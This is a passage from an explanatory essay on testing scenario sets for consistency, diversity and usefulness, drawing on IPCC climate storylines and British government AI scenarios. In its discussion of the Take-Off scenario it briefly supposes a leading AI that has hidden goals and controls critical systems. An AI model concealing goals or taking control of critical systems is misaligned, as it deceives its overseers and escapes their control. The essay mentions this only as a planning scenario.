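| Fast, limited, mild | −1 | +3 | +1 | Fails on all three |
| Slow, wide, intense | +3 | −5 | −1 | Fails on all three |
| Slow, wide, mild | +1 | −1 | −1 | Fails on progress and adoption |
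| Slow, limited, intense | +1 | −5 | −3 | Fails on progress and rivalry |
| Slow, limited, mild | −1 | −1 | −3 | Passes |

In the first row, fast progress adds 2 points to wide adoption, but intense rivalry subtracts 3. Limited adoption therefore has more support, and the combination fails. It could still exist for a while, because the method implies only that adoption would tend to fall, which would turn the first combination into the third.

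The result can depend on a single score. If the team decided that rivalry hinders adoption by only 1 point, the first combination would pass and the third would fail. The same three drivers would then produce a world where advanced AI is widespread instead of one where governments restrict access to it. Readers can find and dispute such scores only if the team publishes them along with its final scenarios.

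The work grows quickly with the number of drivers. For the six uncertainties in the British AI scenarios, using only the two extremes of each, experts would have to give 120 scores, or 60 with the shortcut used here. A workshop could probably manage that in a day. With all five levels of each uncertainty, experts would have to give 750 scores without the shortcut.

### What the method found in the IPCC's scenarios

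In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Schweizer and Kriegler used cross-impact balance to test whether the SRES storylines were consistent and whether the set left out any important kind of future. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The researchers also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations, and found that SRES contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

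The U.S. Climate Change Science Program reviewed the minutes of the SRES meetings, which suggest how this could have happened. The writers themselves worried about apparent inconsistencies in A2, the storyline of a fragmented world. They were so unsure how A2 differed from B2, the world of local solutions, that they repeatedly considered merging the two. Once the modelling began, they did little more work on the storylines and hardly checked them against the numbers.

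Politics also narrowed the set. The modellers had produced two fossil-intensive versions of A1, the fast-growth storyline. At the final approval meeting, the IPCC cut these to one at the request of the Saudi delegation. This removed a scenario of a kind that Schweizer and Kriegler later found to be too rare in the set, although there might have been too few even without the cut.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the later criticism that the highest climate scenarios assumed far too much coal, because a scenario can be consistent and still be implausible. Cross-impact scores record how experts think the drivers affect each other. They don't include an estimate of how much coal people could actually dig up, so a coal-heavy scenario can pass this test even if it requires more coal than could be mined.

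Researchers have since used the method before writing scenarios as well as afterwards. Schweizer's *Reflections on cross-impact balances* presents it as an alternative to relying on expert intuition alone, and Song, Zhang and Lu's *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* applies it to routes to carbon neutrality. People still supply the scores, either directly or from their reading of the literature. But an expert judges one small effect at a time, which others can check more easily than a judgement about a whole scenario.

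### How far apart are the scenarios?

*AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of scenario set. In a narrow set, all the scenarios are close together. An unbalanced set covers the range of possible futures unevenly and leaves much of it empty. A diverse set is spread across the range. According to the paper, most scenarios of sustainable development fit one of six familiar patterns: business as usual, economic optimism, reformed markets, regional competition, regional sustainability and global sustainable development. The scenarios in a new set therefore tend to differ from each other in the same ways as those in older sets.

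Anyone can measure the spread of a set whose writers have scored each scenario on the same drivers. A simple measure of the distance between two scenarios is:

distance = sum of the differences between their scores ÷ largest possible sum

A distance of 0 means that two scenarios have the same scores, and 1 means that they are at opposite ends of every scale. Each of the British scenarios of 2026 has six scores from 1 to 5, so the differences between two scenarios can add up to at most 6 × 4 = 24. Slow Burn scores 1, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3, and Open Frontier scores 1, 5, 2, 3, 3, 2. The differences of 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 add up to 9, so the distance is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.38.

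| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Open Frontier | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Augmented Growth | – | – | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Transformation Economy | – | – | – | 0.33 |

These distances use the scores in the scenarios' headings. The text descriptions of GO-Science's charts give slightly different ones.

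The average distance between two scenarios in the British set is 0.48. Two scenarios with randomly chosen scores would be 0.40 apart on average, and the highest average that five scenarios can reach on these scales is 0.60. The British set is therefore more varied than a random set would be on average, but it does not consist only of extremes.

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, at 0.33. Both have wide adoption, heavy job losses and almost no international cooperation. They differ most in security, where Transformation Economy scores 4 and Take-Off scores 1. The two scenarios may be nearly the same for a minister responsible for unemployment benefits, but they are very different for one responsible for national security, because in Take-Off the leading AI has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

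The measure gives every point on every scale equal weight. If security counted double, the closest pair would be Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, at 0.36. A user should therefore weight the scales to suit the decision and distrust any result that a modest change in the weights would reverse.

### Gaps that an average hides

A set can have a good average distance between its scenarios and still leave out an important combination. GO-Science admits that its set omits a future in which AI is very capable but not widely adopted, which could also mean fewer job losses.

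This future differs enough from the existing scenarios to be added to the set. A hypothetical sixth scenario could score 5 for capability, 1 for access, 2 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for job displacement and 2 for cooperation. The closest existing scenario would be Slow Burn, at a distance of 0.38, so the new scenario would be further from every existing one than Transformation Economy is from Take-Off.

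Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it scores 1 for both security and cooperation. This leaves another, less obvious gap, because a department cannot use the set to test its plans against AI that outperforms experts at almost everything and stays under control. People disagree about whether such a future is plausible, but many AI companies and governments are working towards it.

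A reader can find gaps like these by taking two drivers at a time and looking for all four combinations of high and low, or by listing what every scenario has in common. In SRES, incomes in poor and rich countries converged to some degree in every scenario, partly because critics had called an earlier set biased in favour of rich countries. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program objected that this left out futures in which some poor regions fail to develop. Climate change could do the most harm in those regions.

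Calculations on the published scores can't show whether a scenario set leaves out an important driver. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, helps readers find such gaps by listing factors that its staff considered and dropped. One was a public backlash, defined as over 70% of people in the United States, Europe and China wanting AI development to stop. The staff thought a backlash would matter mainly by making a safety agreement more likely or stopping companies from building larger models. A reader who thinks it would also change elections or lead to boycotts can see that the set leaves out those effects.

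Pereira, Kuiper and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing a toolkit of diverse futures approaches for global environmental assessments*, identify surprise, scale, diversity and imagination as the main weaknesses of global environmental scenarios. They recommend combining global scenarios with ones built locally. Measuring the distances between scenarios assesses only their diversity, because five conventional futures could be far apart and still not surprise anyone.

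### The same measurement on the climate storylines

Carlsen also calculated distances between the five SSPs, using Scenario Diversity Analysis and a different scale from the one above. SSP1 (sustainability) and SSP3 (regional rivalry) are furthest apart, at 5.6. SSP2 (middle of the road) and SSP4 (inequality) are closest, at 2.2, and the next closest pairs are at 3.7.

The ratio of the smallest distance to the largest allows a rough comparison despite the different scales. It is 0.39 for the SSPs and 0.47 for the British AI scenarios, so the British set is slightly more evenly spaced. The comparison is rough because the British team assigned its own scores, on only six scales.

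By Carlsen's measure, the newest climate set loses little by leaving out SSP4, because the closest two scenarios are 3.7 apart without it, compared with 2.2 when it is included. But a researcher who studies inequality would miss SSP4 more than any other scenario.

Carlsen used ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the same five storylines, which took less than 15 minutes. It correctly identified SSP2 and SSP4 as similar. It also correctly paired SSP5 with its nearest neighbour, SSP1, but its explanation was that both focused on sustainable development, when SSP5 is the fossil-fuelled storyline. Carlsen considers the result encouraging, though he warns that other researchers cannot trace or repeat such an analysis. Current models are far better, but the error is a reason to read a chatbot's explanation as well as its answer.

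### Choosing a set for diversity

A team with a long list of consistent combinations can choose the set whose closest pair is furthest apart. Maximising the average distance instead can favour sets that repeat scenarios. For example, a set with two copies of one extreme scenario and three copies of its opposite would have an average distance of 0.60, the highest possible for five scenarios, although it would describe only two futures. The distance between its closest pair would be zero, the lowest possible.

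The British team could have used this rule in 2023 to choose five of its last 13 combinations. There are 1,287 possible sets, and a computer can compare them all in less than a second. The experts could then have discussed the best few sets instead of starting from individual favourites. Under this rule, the 2026 set would score better if the invented scenario of capable but little-used AI replaced Transformation Economy, because the smallest distance would rise from 0.33 to 0.38. However, the set would lose its only scenario in which AI pushes unemployment to recession levels while remaining mostly under human control.

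The rule works only on combinations that have already passed a consistency test. Otherwise, it may choose impossible worlds, such as one where hardly anyone uses AI but AI has taken most jobs, because they are far from everything else.

The IPCC's SRES storylines were not as diverse as they could have been, according to *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg). *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) later measured the diversity of six major global sets and found that they did relatively well. It also notes that adding scenarios covers more of the possible futures but can make the set more repetitive.

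Designers sometimes want two scenarios to be similar. The newest climate set includes two low scenarios that end at almost the same temperature, so that researchers can isolate the effect of a larger overshoot. The AI scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same level of AI capability, which lets readers see how much outcomes depend on factors other than capability.

### Choosing scenarios in which a plan fails

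A team that already has a plan can look for futures in which the plan fails. In an invented example, a government wants to pay for retraining with a tax on wages. An analyst simulates 1,000 futures, and the money runs out in 150 of them. In 120 of those, AI replaces workers so quickly that tax revenue falls just as more people need retraining. In the other 30, few people lose their jobs, but retraining them is expensive and takes years.

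The government should prepare for both problems, so the analyst writes one scenario for each. A team that chose scenarios only for diversity could easily miss the second scenario, because neither AI progress nor unemployment looks extreme in it.

Selecting scenarios only by how badly a policy fails in them can produce a set with too little variety. If the analyst took the two worst failures, both would probably come from the larger group. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues therefore developed a method for finding a small number of scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and also differ from each other (*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, 2016).

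This needs a computer model that can calculate how the plan would do, and no such model exists for most AI policies. It also produces a set for only one plan. A set for a whole government cannot be built around the failures of hundreds of policies, so diversity is the better guide there. GO-Science advises individual departments to then test each policy against all five scenarios, note where it fails, and write more specific stories for their own field.

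### Can a computer find the futures that later happen?

Polyscene approaches coverage differently. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors' aims, and the events that could occur, with the conditions and effects of each event. The software then finds every outcome reachable within a limited number of events and returns one story for each outcome. Two stories count as different only if their outcomes differ on the chosen drivers.

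Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the software on six countries, allowing five events per story, chosen from 65 types that ranged from public statements to armed attacks. Starting from the situation at the beginning of 2021, the software found eight outcomes. It correctly included three wars, between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. It also included two wars that did not happen, between Iran and Ukraine and between Russia and the United States.

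The stories were less accurate than the outcomes they led to. In the story that leads only to war between Iran and the United States, Iran masses its forces and strikes first. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in response. A planner relying on the scenario would have been right to prepare for war but wrong to watch for Iranian troop movements as the warning sign.

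The definition of war also helped, because the researchers counted any exchange of strikes on the other side's forces or territory, even one that lasted two days. But the software classified the starting situation as a war only if there were at least 280 reported uses of force by each side in a week.

They also tested four shipping routes, asking whether each would be closed, whether ships would divert, and whether a manufacturer or refiner that depended on it would have to stop production. These results look good at first:

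| Route | Outcome in the software's set that occurred by the start of 2026 | What the set got wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal | Ships diverted from December 2023 | Factories in Europe stopped production in January 2024 |
| Baltimore | Port closed and ships diverted in 2024 | The story added a surge in demand that no source records |
| Panama Canal | One shipping service diverted in 2024 | The story had a blockage instead of a drought, and a sea route instead of rail |
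| Strait of Hormuz | None | None of the three outcomes occurred |

But the test was almost impossible to fail. For each route, the software returned closure, diversion, and both together, so one of the three had to match whenever a route was closed or ships were diverted, unless production also stopped.

The one outcome that could have revealed a gap in the software's scenario set did occur. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. The software missed this because a production line stops only after a long chain of events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. A somewhat higher limit on the number of events would not have helped, because the Suez set still contained only the same three outcomes when the researchers allowed seven events.

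Abdelwahed and colleagues present these checks as illustrations rather than independent tests. They built the tests in hindsight, and they set the threshold for a closed route using the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, so they did not count that blockage as a success. The software also cannot include an event that nobody has described to it, so the cargo that crossed Panama by train does not appear.

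A fairer test would be to publish a set now and check it in 2031. Even then, including the actual outcome would mean little if the set covered almost every possible outcome. The war test is more impressive than the shipping test because the software left ten of the 15 pairs of countries at peace, and none of those ten pairs fought.

### Has any set changed a decision?

A scenario set can pass all the tests above and still make no difference to planning. People may download it, cite it, use it in a study, or discuss it before a decision, but only a decision that changed because of the set shows that it improved planning. There is little evidence of such changes.

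SRES was used heavily, but mostly as an input to climate models. Most of that work used only a few of its 40 scenarios, typically A2 and B2. This use made SRES valuable to science, but it isn't evidence that any government planned differently because of it.

The US National Assessment, which studied the effects of climate change on the United States from 1997, had much less success with its scenarios of society. Its organisers supplied high, medium and low figures for population, growth and employment. They also asked each regional team to identify the two other social factors that mattered most for its topic and build scenarios from them. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program found that few teams used the approach and none completed the second part. Many either assumed society would stay as it was or ignored it. Some thought any such scenario was too speculative, others felt they lacked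 the expertise, and one team had better population figures of its own.

Britain's climate impacts programme did somewhat better. By 2005, researchers had used its social scenarios in six studies. A 2005 evaluation found that several public bodies and companies were using a 2004 study based on the scenarios, which covered flooding and coastal erosion over the next 30 to 100 years, to inform their decisions. This is some of the best evidence for any environmental set. But the evaluation covered the flood study rather than the scenarios behind it, and using a study to inform a decision doesn't mean the study changed the decision.

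Other evidence has similar limits. Wack, who estimated that up to a third of Shell's decision centres acted on its scenarios, had led the scenario work himself. The IPCC figure in the 2022 climate agreement is stronger evidence of influence on the agreement's text than on emissions. The experts who changed their recommendations in the American transport workshops did not have to build anything.

GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its AI scenarios and that demand for them is regular. This is a good sign, but it does not show that the scenarios changed any policy.

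Better evidence would take little effort to collect. Officials could write down what they intend to do and why before a scenario workshop, just after it, and again a year later. The organisers could also give some teams an ordinary briefing on the same evidence instead of the scenarios, to see whether the scenarios added anything.

### A checklist for readers

Which items a set needs to pass depends on its purpose. Climate modellers can work with unsurprising scenarios, and a workshop meant to provoke discussion can do without precise numbers. A reader with a decision to make can go through the following steps in an afternoon.

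1. Write down the decision before reading the scenarios. If none of them could change it, look for a different set.
2. Compare two or three of the set's figures with today's. If the world has already passed a scenario's end point, correct that scenario or leave it out.
3. In each story, pick the most important action by a government or company and find its motive. Be suspicious if the plot needs the action but the actor does not.
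4. Choose the three drivers that matter most and score how they affect each other. If the others push against one of a scenario's outcomes, look for an explanation in the story.
5. Score all the scenarios on the same drivers and find the closest pair. Ask whether the difference between them would matter for the decision.
6. Take the drivers two at a time and look for missing combinations of high and low. Check whether the writers explain why they left them out.
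7. List everything that is true in all the scenarios. Cross out whatever is practically certain, and treat the rest as hidden assumptions.
8. Find the scenario closest to your own expectations, and then the one you would least like to be true. If either is missing, write a page describing it.
9. Test the plan in every scenario. If it works in all of them, try to write a plausible future in which it fails.
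10. Note the publication date and decide which new development would make the set too old to use.
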